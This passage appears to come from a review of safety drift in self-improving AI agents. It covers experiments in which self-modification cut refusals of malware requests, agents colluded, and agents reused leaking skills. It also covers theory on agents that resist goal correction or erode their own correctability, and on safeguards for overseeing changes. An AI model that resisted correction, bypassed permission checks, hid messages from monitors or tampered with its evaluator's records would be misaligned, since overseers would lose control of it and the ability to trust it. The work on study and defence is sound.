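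The workflow experiment produced a clearer before-and-after result. An automatic search spent 20 rounds improving the workflow that a 72-billion-parameter model used to solve programming exercises. The original workflow generated one answer. The best workflow the search found generated three and added a final step to choose among them, which raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%. On the requests for malicious software, however, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

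Although nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, Shao and colleagues traced the problem to its final step, which favours the most complete answer. In one case, that step chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message about doing so. Selecting answers this way could make refusals much rarer. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the final step always chose code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Attempts by the same model are usually similar, so selection alone would probably leave more refusals than that. Other changes to the workflow may also have contributed to the problem.

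The same model refused 46.3% of these requests at the start of a separate memory experiment, compared with 36.3% here. This 10-point difference, present before any self-improvement, shows how much the refusal rate depends on the surrounding scaffold. The drops in refusals during self-improvement are larger than 10 points, but a small change would be hard to interpret.

### What the remedies restored

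Shao and colleagues tested a simple remedy for each kind of change except self-made tools. For those, they suggested automatic security scans but didn't test them. For weights, they trained the model further on 1,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair safer than the other. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as reference only and to decide independently. For the workflow, they put an instruction in the final step to avoid unsafe answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for weights, and the percentage of refusals for memory and the workflow.

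| What had changed | Original | After self-improvement | With the remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (one 7-billion-weight model) | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 | 72% |
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 28% |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 24% |

The 72% recovery sounds better than it is because the original loss was small. On that set of 400 requests, self-training had turned 18 safe answers unsafe, and the remedy made 13 of them safe again. The note about memory reduced bad decisions in the 40 hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent still solved 60% of its software problems with the note, so its performance did not fall. The workflow remedy worked only after people had found the step that caused the problem, and another search might produce a different step.

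### Easy problems and a collusion game

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose weights stay fixed after training while a record of their choices and rewards grows in the prompt. The idea is that the agents can abandon a trained habit when the record keeps favouring something else.

The first experiment concerns a habit of using a coding tool for mathematics. An agent loses 0.7 units when it uses the tool and 0.2 when it reasons without it. It gains 1.2 for solving an easy problem and 5 for a hard one. Because using the tool loses an extra 0.5 units, it is worthwhile on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, the threshold is 10 points. Agents worked through up to five rounds of easy problems and then faced hard ones. Two versions of the model had extra training to encourage tool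 use, one with GRPO and the other with DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at first | After five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, at first | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
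| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained versions did better than the original model at first but worse by the end. The agents had correctly learned that easy problems don't need the tool, but they applied the same rule to problems that do.

Han and colleagues describe this as a shift towards self-interested strategies, but the payoffs in their experiment suggest otherwise. Over five rounds, the GRPO model saved about 0.20 units per hard problem in costs but lost 0.70 in rewards for correct answers, so a self-interested agent would have kept using the tool. The loss of accuracy also has more than one cause. Between the first and fourth rounds, the GRPO model's tool use fell from 41.4% to 22.3%, yet its accuracy was 52.2% in both rounds. A longer prompt full of easy examples may have made the model worse at hard problems in other ways, and the experiment did not control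 for prompt length.

Tool use is also only a rough proxy for alignment. The GRPO training gave a bonus for using the tool whether or not it helped, so it was sensible for the model to stop using it on easy problems. The experiment shows that a record in the prompt can override a trained habit, but it does not show whether such a record would override a firm refusal to cause harm.

The second experiment put eight agents in a game where each decides whether to collude. Colluders' money grows by 20% if enough agents collude and shrinks by 20% otherwise, while agents who stay out keep what they have. After each round, every agent sees the others' choices and earnings. When success required four colluders, agents without extra training colluded 76.8% of the time at first. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO.

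Collusion spread over the three rounds despite the training when the threshold was two or four, but declined, often almost to zero, when it was six or eight. The reason is that colluding has a higher average payoff than not colluding only when 1.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance of reaching the threshold, so *p* has to exceed one half. If each of the other seven agents colludes 35.7% of the time, independently of the rest, an agent that colludes has about a 95% chance of reaching a threshold of two, 48% for four, 6% for six and less than 0.1% for eight. A threshold of four is therefore close to the tipping point, and the result of the first round can decide the later ones. In one game at that threshold, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

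In that game, "colluding" meant sharing information, which the researchers also call cooperation. So the experiment is better evidence about how a group changes its behaviour than about whether the new behaviour is bad. All the agents also read the same record of payoffs, so each could have worked out that colluding was rewarded without imitating anyone.

A third experiment gave partly contrary results. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some instructed to push it up and others to push it down. The original model and GPT-4.1-mini broke their instructions more often as the rounds went on, while the DPO-trained model rarely broke them in any round. Training can therefore limit drift as agents accumulate experience in some settings, even though the same method failed in the collusion game with a low threshold.

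### Newer models, controls and null results

Two studies from 2026 address gaps in this evidence. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, on websites and in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful tasks. On all three benchmarks, every model carried out more of the harmful tasks with stored experience than without it. The models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are newer than those in the misevolution study.

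They also added a control that the earlier memory experiments lacked. They removed the stored experience and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount, to test whether a longer prompt alone could cause the change. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

| Model | No stored experience | With stored experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
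| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made almost no difference. Agents also became less safe when they retrieved more items of harmless experience at once. The experience consisted of successful procedures, such as opening something and putting an object inside. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that it taught agents to carry on and finish without showing them when to stop. A control with irrelevant experience would have tested this explanation more directly.

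They also read through the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these switches, depending on the model, happened mainly because the stored experience had helped the agent format its commands correctly. Before that, the agent had been safe because it couldn't complete the task. This supports the doubt about base models, since part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in competence. The danger to people near the agent is just as real, but restoring lost safety training wouldn't remove it.

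When the experience included examples of refusing harmful tasks, agents behaved more safely but also began to refuse harmless requests. A developer who tracked only the refusal rate would have counted the overall change as a success.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable skills. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to set up a script that sends a team's private settings files to an outside address, and save it as the team's standard. When someone asks for the standard scripts weeks later, the agent installs the leaking script again. To isolate the effect of saved skills, the researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill library. They alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a fresh session. They had first checked that an agent with an empty library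 did these harmless tasks safely, so any later harm had to come through the skills.

The experiment covered 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, all using MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in the fresh session. The other six did not, which shows that an agent can store an unsafe skill without later acting on it, because it must first retrieve the skill and then follow it. Usefulness was a poor guide to safety, since learning skills made the agents better at harmless work in 15 combinations and more harmful on the malicious tasks in 17.

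These rates don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use, because attackers wrote nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence and the researchers chose types of task that had produced unsafe skills in trial runs. The result complements the work on harmless experience, which involved no attacker but had less control over what passed from one task to the next.

The proposed remedy worked better than a warning in the prompt. One model reviews each new skill and its history, and another can delete or narrow the unsafe parts but cannot add text. When an agent looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. The system also retires skills that have led to harm. On one of the agents, this reduced harm in the fresh session from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%. Some repairs also removed steps that later tasks needed, so the agent completed less of its harmless work in that session.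 A version that first tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks stayed within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent on harmless work and still lowered harm by 16 points.

Stronger models have since surpassed all those used in these studies. The studies cover enough developers and designs that a fault in one model is unlikely to explain the effect, but its size varies too much to predict how large it would be in a current system.

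### Three patterns, and how to see them

In these experiments, self-training gradually reduced safety, one refund changed the service agent within ten rounds, and collusion spread through a group. These three forms of drift call for different kinds of monitoring.

Gradual loss is easy to miss because each step is small. The 7-billion-weight coding model lost 7 points on a set of 400 harmful requests. Spread evenly over 20 checks, that would be fewer than two answers per check, so comparing each version only with the last would probably miss the decline. Detecting it requires a fixed set of tests, a saved copy of the original system and enough requests to reveal a small difference. The judge also has to stay fixed, because, as Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a judge that becomes stricter will make an unchanged system look more dangerous.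 They recommend rescoring saved versions with both the old and new judges.

For a sudden change, timing matters more than the number of tests. The service agent passed its test at round 50 and failed at round 60, and for up to ten rounds in between it could hand out refunds unnoticed. Testing after every new memory would shorten that gap. To find the cause, a monitor also needs a log of what the agent wrote to memory, what feedback prompted it and when the agent retrieved it. Even then, a memory that appears just before a change may not be responsible. Gong and colleagues propose running two copies from the same starting point, one that keeps updating and one with updates frozen, and measuring

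Γ = *E*[ *g*(updating copy) − *g*(frozen copy) ],

where *g* is a safety score and *E* is the average over repeated runs. For the service agent, both copies would start from round 50 and meet the same customers, but only one could store new ratings. If only that copy started giving refunds freely, the stored ratings would be the cause.

A monitor that tests one agent at a time may miss behaviour that spreads between agents. An agent from the collusion game might behave well alone but collude as soon as it reads that five others have done so. A monitor therefore needs to test agents with different group histories, and to track what share of the group has adopted a behaviour and what each agent has read or copied from which others. Agents that fail in the same way may have learned the behaviour separately from the same source, so Gong and colleagues advise removing the suspected source and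 testing the agents that came after it. Reading messages may not be enough either. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Dineen and colleagues in which agents with fixed weights developed hidden ways to pass on confidential information, even though they were instructed not to and a monitor checked each message.

In all three patterns, a good score after a repair can be misleading, because rules derived from the bad change may remain, or the agent may learn the same lesson again. To test for this, researchers need to remove the source, let the system continue to improve and then measure again. Chen, Feng and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little work that repairs everything derived from a bad change or repeats the tests after a system has resumed adapting.

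## What theory says about goals and learning under self-modification

Experiments on drift show what happened to particular systems. Researchers have also tried to prove what any self-modifying system will or cannot do. Their results are exact but rest on assumptions, only some of which hold for language model systems.

### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets the strictest condition for self-modification by requiring a machine to prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. A Gödel machine starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. The axioms describe the computer, the machine's initial code, the environment as far as the designers understand it, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things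 go. That number is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, minus a penalty for the computing it uses.

The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving the program unchanged. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

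This test is stricter than comparing the two programs alone, because a machine that keeps its current program can continue searching and may find a better rewrite. Suppose the current program would earn 100 if it never changed, and a rewrite would earn 110. The machine shouldn't make the change if it can expect 115 by searching longer. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

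The proof guarantees a gain as measured by the machine's present utility function, even when the change is to the utility function itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) quotes a later paper in which Schmidhuber wrote that the machine must first prove such a change "useful according to the present utility function". But the proof does not show that this function matches what people want. A Gödel machine rewarded for customer ratings would rewrite itself to give unnecessary refunds if it could prove that they raise ratings.

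Such proofs are also rarely available. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore skip improvements that it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine must also skip those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much either if no proof exists.

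For language model systems, the lack of axioms is a bigger obstacle to proving that a rewrite is useful than Gödel's theorem is. Developers can describe the hardware, the scaffold's code and the network's arithmetic exactly. But nobody has axioms that predict how a customer will respond to a message, or a practical way to derive what billions of weights will produce when the prompt changes. Schmidhuber allows for axioms that only narrow the range of possible environments, but the more possibilities they leave open, the fewer rewrites the machine can prove useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proof with testing for this reason.

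### Three agents and an easier goal

A machine that can rewrite its utility function could choose one that is easier to satisfy. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would avoid this, because its present goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self shares that goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

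In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future, multiplying the utility of each later step by another factor of γ, a number below 1. The three kinds of agent differ in how they value a future in which they have changed:

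- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and takes into account how the changed agent would act.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. We can use invented numbers to work out what each agent would do. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by playing well. After the change, its moves would no longer affect its utility, and from the next step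 on it would earn only 0.1 per step as measured by the original utility function.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching to the easier goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Refuses |

The realistic agent's total of 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the current step and 0.9 for all later steps. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might switch by accident or damage itself in some other way. The hedonistic agent deliberately switches. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring the old function.

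Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only ever change to policies that are also optimal by its original utility function. In symbols,

*Q*₁(*h*, π*ₜ*(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)).

Here *h* is the history so far, π₁ is the original policy, π*ₜ* is the policy at step *t*, and *Q*₁ is the value of an action under the original utility function. The agent can still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that lose no value. Hibbard had earlier proved a weaker version, which assumed that the agent changes itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues' proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

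The theorem applies only if the agent chooses perfectly and knows what every modification will do. Its utility function and its beliefs about the environment must also not depend directly on its modifications. Even then, the theorem covers only situations the agent actually reaches, and only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent would keep its goal of winning rewards, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

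Language model agents fail the first two conditions. They make mistakes, and neither they nor their developers can fully predict the effect of a weight update. Many also have no explicit utility function to protect. But the loop around the model often has an explicit evaluator, so the three kinds of agent are a useful analogy for the loop. A loop resembles a realistic agent if it runs each new version and scores it with the old evaluator. It is closer to a hedonistic agent if it lets the new version supply its own evaluator, and it repeats the ignorant agent's mistake if it approves changes without running the new version. The theorem does not cover an agent that leaves its evaluator unchanged but alters the records the evaluator reads, as one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

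### Protecting a goal from the people who set it

A realistic agent would refuse a better goal for the same reason it refuses an easier one. Suppose the service agent's utility function counts only customer ratings and it expects to earn 0.9 per step. The shop's owner wants to give it a new goal, solving problems at a reasonable cost, which would lower its ratings to 0.7 from the next step on. With γ again at 0.9, keeping the old goal is worth 9 to the agent and accepting the new one is worth 0.9 + 6.3 = 7.2. Although the owner considers the change an improvement, it is a loss of 1.8 under the agent's current utility function, so the agent would give up any amount of utility below 1.8 to prevent it.

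Everitt and colleagues also conclude that the agent will resist if its designers specified the initial utility function wrongly and want to change it. They infer this from how the agent values the future but don't prove it, because their theorems cover only changes that the agent makes to itself. The property that keeps an agent's goals from drifting can therefore also prevent people from redirecting it. The agent may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility.

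One possible answer is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Hibbard describes a proposal by Dewey in which the agent holds a pool of possible utility functions and weights them according to what it observes. A correction from the owner could then count as evidence about the right goal. But Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning replaces the function by which the agent judges its future, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. To avoid this, the agent would need a lasting goal of satisfying what people intend, so that new evidence changes only its estimate of what they intend. It would also need a sound rule for what counts as evidence, because otherwise it could score higher by influencing the evidence.

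A language model system would resist correction in this way only if it pursued a stable goal, foresaw the correction and had some means of preventing it. Researchers can't yet tell by looking inside the network whether a system has such a goal. A system has few means of preventing correction if people control its weights and evaluator from outside, but more if it can edit its own scaffold.

### When the agent makes small mistakes

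Perfect choice turns out to be essential to the theorem. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices fall short of the best possible value by at most a small amount, ε. They proved that after *t* steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss of value from that point on can be as large as

min( ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

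The second term is the most value an agent can have, so a loss of that size is total. The first term grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1)δ at the first step. An agent that tolerates small losses today can therefore choose a future self that performs terribly later.

For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent starts within 0.1% of the maximum value of 10. The possible loss grows to about 0.1 by step 23 and reaches the full 10 by step 67. If γ is 0.99, the agent gives more weight to the future, and the possible loss does not become total until step 918.

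Other imperfections do not get worse over time. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 in every situation, it can lose at most 0.2 of the 10. If its beliefs about what will happen next are off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65. These limits are the same however long the agent runs, because it won't change itself in a way that looks worse by its own beliefs and goals. The limit of 0.2 applies only if the utility function is nearly right everywhere, so wrong goals can still do harm.

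The exponential loss is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to it, but they don't claim every agent will. They also assume the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. The loss is a problem only for people who give later steps more weight than the agent does. Developers often do, since they may add discounting just to make the calculations manageable.

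Language model agents make imperfect choices, and no developer can guarantee that the loss from every mistake is below some small ε, so their total losses could exceed the formula's bound. But people do intervene, and Tětek and colleagues also prove that if the agent is within ε of the best choice at a given moment, it loses at most ε from that moment on. Checking each new version against the original goal would therefore stop the losses from accumulating, provided the checks cover the version's long-run behaviour as well as its next few tasks.

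### How much a changing learner can learn

An agent can also keep its goal but lose the conditions that let it learn reliably from data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when this happens. They treat a learner as something that uses a set of examples to pick a predictor from a family. The family is learnable if, given enough examples, the learner will almost certainly pick a predictor nearly as accurate on new cases as the best one in the family. The number of examples needed may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on where the data come from.

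Whether a family is learnable in this sense depends on its capacity. Wang and colleagues mostly measure capacity by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way using two labels. A classical result says that a fixed family is learnable if and only if its capacity is finite. Their theorem extends this to a learner that changes its own family. The problem remains learnable if and only if all the families the learner can reach under its own rule for accepting changes, combined into one large family, have finite capacity.

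They illustrate this with polynomials. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, each labelled plus or minus. The learner computes a polynomial of degree *d* and predicts the label from its sign. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line and crosses zero at most once, so it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, but a polynomial of degree 2 can. A polynomial of degree *d* crosses zero at most *d* times, which gives the family a capacity of *d* + 1. The learner may raise the degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility, for instance because the new family fits its examples better.

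Suppose the true rule is that positive numbers get a plus, but 4 of the 20 labels in the training data are wrong. A polynomial of degree 1 can express the true rule, which scores 80% on these examples. By degree 19, the learner can fit all 20 labels and score 100%, but it has learned the four errors and will mislabel new points close to them. More data will reveal these mistakes, but the learner can respond by raising the degree again. Each version has finite capacity and each accepted change raises the score, but the polynomials of all degrees together have infinite capacity, so no amount of data guarantees a good result. If the developers cap the degree at 5, enough data will lead the learner close to the best rule within that limit.

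Wang and colleagues see the same pattern in coding agents that keep adding parts, such as a planner, a store of code templates or a repair loop, until the visible tests pass. Changing how the learner searches a fixed family, for example by setting a new learning rate, does not add capacity. By this standard, SEAL's weight updates stay within one family because the shape of the network doesn't change, while the "sleep" method enlarges the family by adding weights.

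On a real computer, the capacity is always finite. A finite collection of *N* predictors has a capacity of at most log₂ *N*. A scaffold of up to 10,000 characters, at 8 bits each, can be any of roughly 2^80,000 programs, so the capacity is at most about 80,000. The useful comparison is with the amount of data, and 80,000 is far larger than the 60 tasks on which the Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its variants.

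But large capacity doesn't make failure certain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well from far less data than worst-case theory requires. Their theorem also assumes that examples arrive independently from a source that never changes. A customer service agent breaks that assumption whenever the refunds it gives change what customers ask for next. So the theorem shows when learning can't be guaranteed in general, but it doesn't imply that language model systems will stop learning.

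### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues also propose a rule that keeps a learner on the safe side of this boundary. It accepts a change only if the change passes two gates:

- **Validation:** error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε + τ), where both errors come from a validation set, examples that the learner did not train on.
- **Capacity:** every predictor the new version can choose belongs to one fixed family with a capacity of at most *K*.

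Here ε is a limit on how far the measured error can be from the true error for any predictor in the fixed family, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. The new version's measured error must then be at least 5 points lower than the old version's. In the worst case, the old version is 2 points better than it measured and the new one is 2 points worse, which still leaves a true gain of 1 point. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so a learner that starts 10 points above the lowest possible error can make at most ten changes.

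The rule lets the learner reuse the same validation set many times, which usually leads to overfitting. Reuse works here because developers choose the family, the cap and the thresholds before anyone sees the validation results, and ε holds for the whole family at once. If they change any of these afterwards, they need fresh data or a method designed for repeated use.

The capacity cap determines how much validation data the rule needs. Leaving out constant factors, ε is √((*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For an ε of 2 points and a δ of 5%, a capacity of 10 requires about 32,500 examples, and a capacity of 80,000 requires about 200 million. Existing benchmarks are therefore far too small for the rule to certify agents that can rewrite their entire scaffold, unless someone finds a tighter measure of their capacity.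 Wang and colleagues say that measuring capacity when a system changes several parts at once is still an open problem.

The two gates protect only what the validation set measures. The guarantee also fails if the agent can rewrite the gates, so in practice, either something outside the agent must protect them or any change to them must meet the same capacity limit.

### Losing the ability to accept correction

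Learnability concerns whether the agent can learn from data at all. An agent might keep learning well from its tasks while learning less and less from people. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that tests of current behaviour cannot rule this out. It argues that developers should also check that a system remains "teachable", meaning that a limited amount of correction still changes its behaviour in a general way.

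Their simplest example is a learner with two sources of feedback. Written as a formula, each update is

change = *a* × (lesson from task reward) + *b* × (lesson from human correction).

If the agent can edit *a* and *b*, and corrections tend to reduce its reward, an edit that halves *b* looks like an improvement. After five such edits, the same correction has one thirty-second of its original effect. The agent still accepts feedback, its task scores may still be rising, and it behaves as before on familiar tests, so people would notice the difference only if they tried to correct it.

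The realistic agent resisted correction because it foresaw a loss. Here, selection for higher reward is enough to produce resistance, even if the agent foresees nothing and doesn't want to avoid correction. Wang and colleagues describe two other ways this could happen. An agent might discard concepts, such as consent, that don't help with its tasks, and then be unable to generalise from a correction that depends on them. Or it might adopt a rule for accepting changes that rejects any edit that would make it easier to correct.

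So far, this rests more on argument than on evidence. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers either up to a limit or well past it, then gave both groups the same correction. The correction raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the classifiers that stopped at the limit and by 0.44 points in those that continued. The results varied by 0.39 and 0.33 points respectively, so the difference may be noise. The classifiers also never edited their own update rule, which is central to the argument. Wang and colleagues cite stronger support from research on loss of plasticity, in which neural networks trained for a long time on changing data gradually lose the ability to learn new things.

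In most language model systems that update their weights, the update procedure is ordinary code outside the model, so the model can't change *b* directly. But an agent that can rewrite its own rule for selecting memories could get the same effect as changing *b* by editing one line. To detect this, developers could give every version the same set of corrections and measure how much each version's behaviour changes in related cases outside the set.

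### Why no checker can judge every change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that, if self-modification is unrestricted, no program can examine any self-modifying system and determine whether its next change will preserve some safety property. Such a program would be the most general safeguard.

Let *P* be a property of a program's behaviour, such as giving a permitted answer to every request. Let Φ be the procedure that turns each program *x* into its successor, Φ(*x*). The theorem is that, under three conditions, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether *x* and Φ(*x*) either both have *P* or both lack it. First, the successor's behaviour must depend only on the original program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. Second, a program that never answers must lack *P*, and so must its successor.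 Third, at least one program that has *P* must have a successor that lacks it.

The proof applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. To test whether a program *z* stops, one could put it in front of a program that has the property, so that the combined program starts answering only when *z* finishes. The combined program has the property exactly when *z* stops, so an algorithm that decides the property would also determine whether *z* stops.

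Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether even a system already known to be safe will stay safe after its next change. This does not follow, because the theorem is about all programs and the question can be much easier for the safe ones. In the paper's example, *P* is the property of giving an answer for every input, and Φ removes the answers for every input except 0. Every program that has *P* therefore loses it, so a checker that always predicted the loss would be right about every safe system.

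A different result does apply when people know the current system well. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) fix the current program and allow any program as its proposed replacement. They prove that no gate can always reach a verdict, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a replacement that runs a copy of the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The same limit applies to a gate that makes random choices and is wrong up to a third of the time, and to one that only has to find a single improvement in a list of proposals. Moser and colleagues wrote their three main theorems in the proof language Lean, so a computer can check them.

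These theorems rule out a gate that is right about every possible change, but not one that rejects any change it can't decide on, as the Gödel machine does. Many changes are easy to prove harmless, such as an edit that only renames a variable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict a system to a small set of permitted changes, and discusses requiring the system to supply a proof of safety that a simple checker can verify. The checker will reject some safe changes because nobody has found a short enough proof.

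Developers can sometimes guarantee a limit on an agent's behaviour without analysing the agent. Suppose the shop's payment system refuses any refund above £50 and the service agent cannot alter that system. The agent then cannot make a larger refund, however it rewrites itself. This guarantee covers only the size of each refund, so the agent could still make many refunds of £49.

A gate can also judge every change correctly if it only has to apply a limited test. Moser and colleagues show that with a fixed time limit and a finite list of proposals, a gate can run them all and reliably find one that scores higher, if one exists. But the guarantee covers only the test score. They construct a series of updates in which every accepted change raises the test score and lowers the true score. This could happen if the test lasts 100 steps and each version does slightly better during the test but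 much worse afterwards. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* likewise settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps, on the grounds that a system can't certify its own future reasoning.

Undecidability requires programs with unlimited memory and running time, which no language model system has. A fixed model that reads up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5,000 possible inputs. A checker could in principle try them all, but no computer could finish. An agent with tools and outside storage is closer to the unlimited programs in the theorems and is even harder to check. A proof also needs an exact definition of what it is proving. Developers can define a refund limit or an access permission exactly and enforce it on today's systems. Nobody has written an exact definition of good customer service, so developers have to rely on tests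 for that.

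## Human oversight of each change

Developers who can't prove that a system will behave well have to rely on tests, but a self-adaptive system soon changes from the version they tested. Gong and colleagues therefore argue for controlling the process of adaptation as well as checking its results. On this view, somebody has to decide which changes a system may keep, on what evidence, and how to undo them.

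### The argument for overseeing the process

A test of a self-adaptive system doesn't cover the changes the system makes afterwards. Suppose the online shop tests its service agent in January and it handles refunds properly. By March the agent has stored 200 new notes, and nobody has tested it with them. Monthly tests would help, but the agent could start failing between them. The simulated service agent described earlier went from passing its test to failing it within ten rounds.

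Errors can also carry over into later work and new models. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and doesn't save it, while the other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for the task and uses it again in later work. If developers then train a new model on records of that work, the model may learn the workaround too. A reviewer who checked only the original action would rate the two agents equally, although only the second agent's error can spread.

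The last premise is that a change is easiest to stop before the system keeps it. Before an agent saves a new skill, stopping it means discarding one proposal. Afterwards, someone has to find every skill, workflow and model derived from it. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that one successful attempt proves an attack works, but proving a recovery requires checking every place where the fault could come back into use.

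Some effects of a change, however, appear only in use. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic gate for rules that an agent writes for itself. The gate lets a proposed rule influence the agent during a trial so that its effects can be measured. This kind of gate stops a bad change from becoming permanent, but can't prevent all the harm the change does during the trial.

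The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a person or a test can tell a good change from a bad one when the system proposes it. If neither can, reviewing changes early is no better than reviewing them late. Most of the evidence on oversight is relevant to whether this premise is true.

### Six safeguards

Gong and colleagues group the controls under four headings, which can be separated into six safeguards:

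| Safeguard | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what may change | A proposed change and a list of protected parts | The operator writes the list, and ordinary code enforces it | A change that may go on to testing, or a block |
| Tests before a change is kept | The old and new versions and a set of tasks | A rule fixed in advance | A pass or a rejection |
| An evaluator the system can't edit | The system's output and independent logs | A program or judge outside the system | A score, with the evidence for it |
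| Human approval | The change, its test results and its predicted effects | A named person | Approval, refusal or a request for more tests |
| A record of descent | Every decision, and the source of every change | Nobody, since the scaffold records everything | A history linking each change to whatever came from it |
| Rollback | A fault and a saved version | The operator or an automatic check | An earlier version, running again |

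### Limits on what may change

The simplest safeguard is a list of parts that the system is not allowed to change. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding agent is allowed to propose new skills but not to edit the security tests or give itself more permissions.

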